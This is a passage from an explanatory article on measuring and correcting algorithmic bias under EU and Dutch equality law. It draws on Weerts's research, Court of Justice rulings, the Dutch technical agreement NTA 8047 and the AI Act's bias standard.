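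Levelling down means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off. It can happen when a model predicts better for one group and nobody can improve it for the other. Suppose a test detects 90% of ill men and 70% of ill women, with the same false positive rate for both, and nobody can improve it for women. Equalised odds at that false positive rate then requires detection among men to fall to 70%. For every 1,000 ill men, 200 more would go untreated, and no woman would be better off.

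A well-known method by Moritz Hardt and colleagues can produce this result by making some decisions at random. It gives a group two thresholds and draws lots for people whose scores fall between them, so two men with identical records can get different decisions. The thresholds can be any distance apart, so the lottery may not be limited to borderline cases, where it might seem acceptable. In an extreme case, everyone in the group could get a random decision.

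Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy think levelling down might be defensible when places are scarce. Wrongly rejecting a man for an interview frees a place for a woman, and past injustice might justify that, but misdiagnosing a man does not help any woman.

Two rulings by the Court of Justice also count against levelling down as a legal remedy. *Milkova* (2017) concerned a Bulgarian law that protected some employees with disabilities against dismissal but did not protect civil servants with disabilities in the same way. *Cresco* (2019) concerned an Austrian law that gave members of four churches a paid holiday on Good Friday. The Court held that when a law discriminates, the disadvantaged group must receive the same advantage as the favoured group until the legislature restores equal treatment. In *Cresco*, employers therefore had to offer the holiday to other employees who asked for it.

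The rulings do not ban levelling down altogether. Austria responded to *Cresco* by abolishing the special Good Friday holiday. Neither case involved an algorithm. But a company would struggle to use the rulings to argue that making its predictions worse for men had remedied discrimination against women.

### How much fairness work can software do?

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software searches for a good model using a dataset and a metric supplied by the user. It tries different learning algorithms, ways of preparing the data, and settings, such as how strongly to discourage complicated patterns. It returns the combination with the lowest average error on data held back from training. In fairness-aware AutoML, the user also supplies a fairness metric.

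One way to combine accuracy and fairness is to set a limit on measured unfairness, say 0.075, and have the software return the most accurate model within it. Another is to have it return the Pareto front, the set of models that cannot be improved on one goal without doing worse on the other. In *Can Fairness be Automated?*, Weerts and colleagues see more value in the Pareto front because it shows people the available trade-offs before they choose. A fixed limit is also hard to justify in the EU because the law does not set one.

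Weerts and her co-authors see promise in AutoML. They cite Perrone and colleagues, who found that tuning ordinary learning algorithms worked at least as well as tuning those designed for fairness. Dooley and colleagues got similarly encouraging results for face recognition by searching over network designs. But researchers have typically tested fairness-aware AutoML on only one to four datasets, and Weerts and her co-authors refuse to endorse claims of progress in fairness based on existing benchmarks.

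AutoML can automate much of the work of selecting, tuning and evaluating models. It could also warn users that a group is too small for a reliable estimate, or that different base rates may reflect biased records or real inequality. People still have to decide what the model is for. A municipality could use machine learning to look for benefit fraud, or to find residents who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. People also have to judge the data, choose the groups and metrics, and consider changes outside the model. If a court uses a model to predict reoffending, for example, sending the people it flags to community service instead of jail would make each false positive less harmful.

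The paper ends with eight guidelines for developers of these systems:

- State the system's assumptions and limitations.
- Help users find sources of harm, including those outside the model.
- Add deliberate friction, so that users stop to think before accepting a result.
- Warn users when there is too little data to support a conclusion.
- Support evaluation beyond simple metrics, and do not enforce demographic parity without modelling the social context.
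- Explain why the system searches some kinds of model and not others.
- Test the system on realistic tasks.
- Let users try out changes quickly.

The call for friction is in tension with the call for speed, but it is justified because people tend to trust automated recommendations too much and have even less reason to question a model that already satisfies a fairness metric.

### Are corrections positive action?

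Positive action means measures that favour a disadvantaged group to make up for existing inequality. EU directives allow member states to adopt such measures but generally do not require them. The Court has readily accepted outreach and training but has been strict about preferences in hiring.

In *Kalanke* (1995), a German public employer chose a woman over an equally qualified man because women were under-represented at that pay level. The Court rejected this preference because it gave women "absolute and unconditional priority". In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer assessed each candidate individually and could still choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a university policy that allowed hiring a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

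Many algorithmic corrections would fail these tests. If women have a lower threshold, a man and a woman with the same score can get different outcomes automatically, without anyone looking at their circumstances. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) report in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that Philipp Hacker and other legal scholars have compared group fairness metrics to quotas. They agree that few corrections would survive if courts took this view. An employer might be allowed to treat scores within 0.05 of each other as equal and prefer the woman within that range, provided that a person could effectively review and overturn the preference. But it is unclear whether a judge would accept that scores of 0.90 and 0.92 show equal qualifications.

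Their main argument is that many corrections only avoid discrimination, which the law already requires. Calling these corrections preferential treatment assumes that the system was neutral before anyone corrected it. They describe three versions of this mistaken assumption.

The first is to assume that data is neutral. If managers rated women too low, a model trained on their ratings will do the same, and correcting this gives no woman an advantage over an equally able man. The organisation needs evidence that the records are wrong, and it can still overcorrect. Suppose managers rated 50% of men and 30% of women as suitable, but 40% of the women actually were. Raising women's selection rate to 40% corrects the error, but raising it to 50% to achieve demographic parity could be positive action.

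The second mistake is to assume that predictive models are neutral. A model that is less accurate for one group may discriminate against it, as in the complaint about exam software. Giving more weight to that group's records during training can improve predictions for the group without harming anyone else. Even using sex as an input could be lawful if, for example, it helps a model recognise heart disease that presents differently in women. A fixed bonus or penalty for one sex is much harder to defend after *Test-Achats*, the ruling against sex-based insurance premiums.

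The third mistake is to assume that algorithmic decision-making is neutral. Accurate predictions do not determine which policy is right. Austria's employment service used a model to predict jobseekers' prospects and gave less support to those with the best and worst prospects, and it called the system objective. Sweden, by contrast, used statistical profiling to give extra support to the people with the lowest prospects.

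In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considered a similar question from the dating app Breeze. The company suspected that its algorithm disadvantaged users with dark skin or a non-Dutch background, and asked whether recommending them as often as other users would be preferential treatment. The institute said that it would not be, and that Breeze had to take measures.

This supports the argument that a correction can be a way to avoid discrimination. But the institute's rulings are not binding, and a dating app has no equivalent of the better-qualified candidate in *Abrahamsson*. According to Weerts and colleagues, the algorithm amplified users' preferences in a way that made its predictions less accurate for these groups. The ruling therefore does not establish what a company may do when its predictions are accurate.

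### What if the predictions are accurate?

Suppose a hiring model predicts equally well for both sexes and its target variable is sound, but fewer women qualify because fewer had the chance to train. The arguments about faulty data and weak models do not apply here. The employer still makes a value judgement when choosing a threshold, but that does not entitle it to set a different one for each sex. A lower threshold for women would favour some of them over men with better scores, much like the policy in *Abrahamsson*. Scholars who classify such corrections as positive action have their strongest case in this situation.

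Weerts and her co-authors accept part of this. They write that an explicit preference for one group can be positive action, and that differences caused by real inequality are easier to justify under the rules on indirect discrimination. But they argue that society today is not a neutral baseline, which makes the line between avoiding discrimination and positive action artificial. This argument is persuasive as moral criticism but less so as a prediction of how the Court would rule. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), the Court refused to require an employer to design its pension scheme around the family responsibilities that kept women from qualifying. In her 2026 report, Weerts calls the boundary in such cases a complicated normative question.

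An employer would face less legal risk by changing the rule for everyone, for example by dropping a requirement that has little to do with the job. Organisations can also change how they act on accurate predictions. Clinics often double-book appointment slots to save time. They disproportionately put patients from groups with high no-show rates in those slots, so these patients wait longer. Samorani and colleagues, whom Weerts and her co-authors cite, found that minimising the wait of the group expected to wait longest reduced the disparity at a similar cost.

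Weerts and her co-authors also propose changing the law to create a positive duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. One template for it is employers' existing duty to make reasonable accommodation for workers with disabilities. An organisation would have to justify any target variable associated with a protected characteristic, take differences in accuracy into account when building the model, and justify how it turns predictions into decisions. It would have to show that it had taken appropriate and effective steps to avoid unlawful discrimination.

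Such a duty could help organisations that now avoid corrections for fear of liability. But in the case of the accurate hiring model, an employer could still break the law by lowering the threshold only for women, unless the Court or the legislature relaxed the limits on positive action.

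## How should regulators and AI Act standards deal with bias?

In her January 2026 report, Weerts concludes that comparing groups can reveal a possible problem but can neither prove discrimination nor rule it out. A regulator who looked only at a fairness metric would miss much of what matters legally, such as whether the system achieves its purpose and whether a less harmful alternative exists. Technical standards have a similar problem, because they work best for things people can measure.

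The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights commissioned the report to find out which quantitative methods are common, how far they overlap with the legal test, and how developers use them. Weerts reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 people for about an hour each between July and September 2025: seven consultants, five data analysts or data scientists, and two programme managers. She approached people who already worked on the responsible use of algorithms, so they probably knew more about testing for bias than most of their colleagues. She concentrated on systems that sort or select people and left out generative AI.

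### Four questions about a group comparison

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, checks whether students who receive a grant for living away from home actually do. These checks fell disproportionately on students with a non-European migration background. Weerts cites a 2024 study by Algorithm Audit, which found that when staff selected students for home visits by hand, they chose students from this group six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin. An algorithm trained on the results of such visits could learn the same pattern.

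Weerts lists four questions that determine how closely a comparison like this matches the legal test. An organisation has to decide which outcome to compare and whether that outcome is a disadvantage in law. A selective check is a disadvantage even if no penalty follows, because it raises the chance of a penalty. A higher risk score can also count, even for people who stay below the cut-off for a check. Selection rates and error rates therefore fit the legal test better than measures of how accurate the scores are. For example, if a model's scores separate offenders from non-offenders less well in one group, that alone does not show whether the group is checked more often.

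The organisation must also choose which characteristics to examine, and it often lacks data on them. EU data protection law forbids processing information about ethnic origin or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The DUO auditors used records from Statistics Netherlands, which include migration background but not religion or sexual orientation. Some interviewees had tried postcodes as a rough substitute. Researchers at CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, have built a tool that lets a third party run the test, so the agency never sees the sensitive data.

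The next step is to choose the reference population, the people in a comparable situation. For DUO, the obvious choice is other students who receive the same grant, since only they could face this check. For fraud checks on small businesses in one sector, Weerts says the relevant ethnic make-up is that of the sector, not the whole country. Her interviewees reported no difficulty choosing a reference population. Since the choice can decide a court case, their answer may mean that they simply compare whoever is in the dataset.

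Finally, the organisation decides how large a gap it will accept before it intervenes. Computer scientists often borrow the four-fifths rule from American employment guidelines, under which a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the reference group's. Weerts rejects the rule for the Netherlands because it belongs to another legal system, and adds that it cannot settle a discrimination case in the United States either.

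As in *Seymour-Smith*, the ratio also depends on which shares one compares. Suppose an agency visits 6% of one group of students and 1% of another. The first group's visit rate is six times as high, as in the DUO figure. But 94% of the first group and 99% of the second receive no visit, and the ratio of those shares is 0.95, which easily satisfies the four-fifths rule.

Weerts uses the law's test of objective justification instead of a fixed number. An agency can check whether its algorithm works by comparing the share of violations among the people the algorithm selects with the share in a random sample. If the algorithm treats groups differently and does no better than chance, the agency has no defence. The agency also needs to know what the algorithm detects. People whose first language is not Dutch may make more mistakes on forms, and a model that treats those mistakes as fraud will select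 them more often without finding more fraud.

An agency must also use any reasonable alternative that discriminates less, even if it costs slightly more or works slightly less well. Weerts thinks this makes complex models that treat groups differently hard, perhaps impossible, to justify, because nobody can show that the part causing the difference is both relevant and indispensable. Courts have not settled this. If they agreed with her, agencies would have a strong reason to prefer simple rules they can defend one at a time.

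### What practitioners do and what they want

None of the 14 interviewees used technical corrections, often called "debiasing" methods, and several were reluctant to use them or opposed them. This is striking because computer scientists have proposed hundreds of such methods and Weerts had sought out people who work on these problems. But 14 people from one country's public and semi-public sector cannot show how common the methods are elsewhere.

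The interviewees mostly tried to prevent problems by choosing inputs carefully. Their organisations generally leave out protected characteristics and obvious proxies, and some ask subject experts whether each remaining variable is relevant. Weerts warns that this has a limited effect in machine learning, because the remaining variables can still act as proxies when combined.

Many of the obstacles interviewees described were organisational. Some organisations avoid testing for bias because they fear for their reputation, and it is often unclear whether the law obliges them to test. A data protection assessment can take years. Existing frameworks contain so many questions that filling them in can become a box-ticking exercise, although many interviewees thought the discussion about whether the algorithm is justified mattered most. Several said developers should not have to decide whether a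 gap is proportionate, but felt that organisations sometimes left too much of that decision to developers. They wanted clearer steps and access to other organisations' cases, which are usually kept private.

The institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens in Dutch) turned the findings into short guidance, *Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen*. The institute tells organisations to bring together at least a lawyer, a subject expert and a data scientist, and to describe the disadvantage in plain language before choosing a metric. When the statistics are too uncertain, they should leave the variable out. If they cannot fix an unjustified over-selection of a protected group, they may not use the algorithm.

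According to the guidance, organisations can prevent direct discrimination by excluding criteria that are themselves protected characteristics. But Weerts notes in her report that some proxies may also make discrimination direct, as she and her co-authors argued in 2024. An organisation that relied only on the guidance might delete "sex" from its data but keep "husband" and "wife", which reveal it.

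### The Dutch Technical Agreement

Dutch public bodies now have a more detailed guide in NTA 8047, a Dutch Technical Agreement on testing profiling algorithms for possible discrimination. The standards body NEN published it in mid-2026. According to NEN, the comment period for the draft ended on 20 April 2026. Such agreements are voluntary and fill gaps where no formal standard exists. Weerts was involved in the project, which she described to Cursor as a joint guideline on how to use fairness methods properly. The research organisation TNO, which contributed technical expertise, says 35 organisations took part, including the tax administration, universities and civil society groups.

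The agreement is intended for systems that do not qualify as AI under the EU AI Act, such as fixed rules for selecting files, according to Digital Government's *Technical agreement on testing profiling algorithm now available* (2026). These systems can also discriminate, and equality law applies to them whether or not the AI Act does. The Dutch interior ministry plans to test the agreement in pilots.

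TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms* (2026) describes a 65-page document that organisations can use largely as a checklist. It covers the algorithm's purpose and context, the data and assumptions, testing and monitoring, and transparency and accountability. TNO's Cor Veenman says demographic parity is one minimum requirement, meaning that if 10% of the population has a migration background, one would expect a similar share among the people selected. An organisation that finds a significant deviation must justify it or revise its approach.

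This sounds stricter than Weerts's position, but the two are compatible if the organisation treats the deviation as something to explain. A court does something similar when it presumes discrimination and asks the defendant to justify a rule. Whether there is a deviation depends on what "population" means. For the DUO checks, the share of all Dutch residents with a migration background would be a poor benchmark, because students who receive the grant may differ from the country as a whole. Veenman also stresses that the agreement does not guarantee non-discrimination and organisations remain responsible for their own decisions.

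### What the AI Act asks for

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets data rules for the systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring or in deciding on public benefits. Providers, the organisations that develop a system or have it developed, must examine their data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

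Article 10 requires providers to consider what their data are supposed to measure, which is close to Weerts's concern about poor target variables. It does not prescribe a fairness metric or threshold. Even good data cannot prevent every kind of discrimination. An inspector may trust a risk score too much, or an agency may use a sound model for a purpose that does not justify the burden on the people it selects. Tim Peute, a policy adviser at the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, told Cursor that regulators should therefore look at the broader context as well as bias. The institute is one of the authorities that protect fundamental rights under the Act.

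The Act also addresses the shortage of sensitive data. Article 10(5) originally let providers of high-risk systems process such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment extends the legal basis for some of this processing. That could help more organisations answer Weerts's second question, about protected characteristics. An agency whose fixed rules do not count as AI would still need a different legal basis.

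### How far along is the bias standard?

Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards requested by the European Commission, are meant to set out the details of how to comply with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, have given this work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Its experts write a draft, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. A provider may also comply in another way but must then show that its approach is good enough.

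The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, covers how to assess and treat bias in AI systems, including bias from data and design choices. Work on it began in November 2024. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists a draft edition dated November 2026. The standard was therefore unfinished in late 2026, and following it could not yet give anyone a presumption of compliance.

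The Omnibus has given the committee more time. It took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk obligations would have applied, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The obligations will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). Lawmakers delayed them partly so that companies would have the standards before the obligations began, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

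The timetable is still tight. A related standard on quality management went out for public comment on 30 October 2025 (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) listed its approval vote as closed on 11 June 2026 and the standard as not yet harmonised. If the bias draft went out for comment in November 2026 and moved at the same pace, its vote would close around June 2027. That would leave about six months for the Commission to publish the reference and for companies to apply the standard.

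CEN and CENELEC have also shortened the procedure. If the comment round on an AI standard has a positive result, they can skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. Companies are therefore more likely to have a standard in time, but a serious objection to the bias standard could go unanswered until after publication.

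### Can a standards committee decide what is fair?

There is a good case for standards. Tadema (2024), an AI governance consultant for the Dutch government and a member of JTC 21, argues in *AI en standaarden* that harmonised standards are enforceable because they are measurable and testable. A common method would also ease Wachter and colleagues' worry about companies picking flattering metrics. Weerts's interviewees asked for practical guidance, including which steps they should take at a minimum and how to test small datasets. Technical experts can provide much of that without deciding how much inequality is acceptable.

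Organisations other than companies also take part in the committee. Smith counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21, including the European Trade Union Confederation and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. They can comment on drafts, but the national bodies vote. In its 2023 request, quoted in *Standardised bias*, the Commission also told the standards bodies to minimise risks to fundamental rights, so a committee that ignored discrimination would not be following the request.

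The objection is that some of the necessary choices are legal and moral. DIN's summary of prEN 18283 mentions bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This wording may not cover everything in the standard, but it shows the risk of letting providers and deployers decide which bias matters. An employer might be content with a system that rejects most applicants who took parental leave, but a court could find that it discriminates against women, whatever the specification said.

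A presumption of compliance covers only the AI Act's requirements, so a company that follows the standard can still lose a case under the equality directives. But judges might treat a certificate as evidence that the company took care, and people who suspect discrimination might decide that a claim is hopeless. A numerical threshold would make both more likely, because it would look like an official limit on discrimination even though the Court of Justice has never set one.

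Weerts does not appear to have taken a public position on the JTC 21 draft, so her view must be inferred from her 2026 report. Her conclusions fit a standard that requires providers to document the four choices behind a comparison, report the uncertainty in small samples, check whether the target variable measures the right thing, and look for the cause of a gap before correcting it. They are inconsistent with certifying a system as fair once a metric falls within a set range, or recommending a technical correction for every gap.

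This kind of standard would settle much of the dispute, because engineers could standardise the investigation and leave the verdict to regulators and courts. But as her interviewees know well, an organisation can complete every step and still write down poor reasons, so somebody with legal authority has to read those reasons and be willing to reject them.

### Should governments stop using fraud-detection algorithms?

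Some critics think better testing is not enough. In May 2026 the Staatscommissie, the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism, concluded that the law sets too few limits on government profiling and that profiling often leads to discrimination as a result. It also found that agencies presented profiling as a technical choice, so there was often no explicit democratic decision about whether it was desirable. A month later, in *Automating Suspicion* (2026), Amnesty International questioned whether risk profiling can ever be safe in high-risk areas. It cited many failures and remarkably little published evidence that the systems work.

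Weerts had already discussed Amnesty's view with Cursor that spring. She said Amnesty believed it might be better for the Dutch government to stop fraud detection, because it had shown so clearly that it could not do it properly. She agreed to some extent, but described herself as "still an engineer at heart" and thought fraud detection should be possible in some cases if an organisation really did it right.

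She added that doing it right is expensive, because an agency has to develop and maintain the algorithm and involve all the necessary experts. She questioned whether this was the most efficient approach and suggested that preventing fraud might be better. Fraud is also harder to establish than the train breakdowns she discussed in 2023, since an inspector must judge whether a wrong answer on a form was deliberate.

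Weerts is more permissive than Amnesty, but her legal analysis narrows the difference. If the evidence of effectiveness is as weak as Amnesty found, many agencies whose algorithms select one ethnic group more often could not justify them today. They would have to show that the algorithms are effective, for example by comparing them with random checks, or stop using them.
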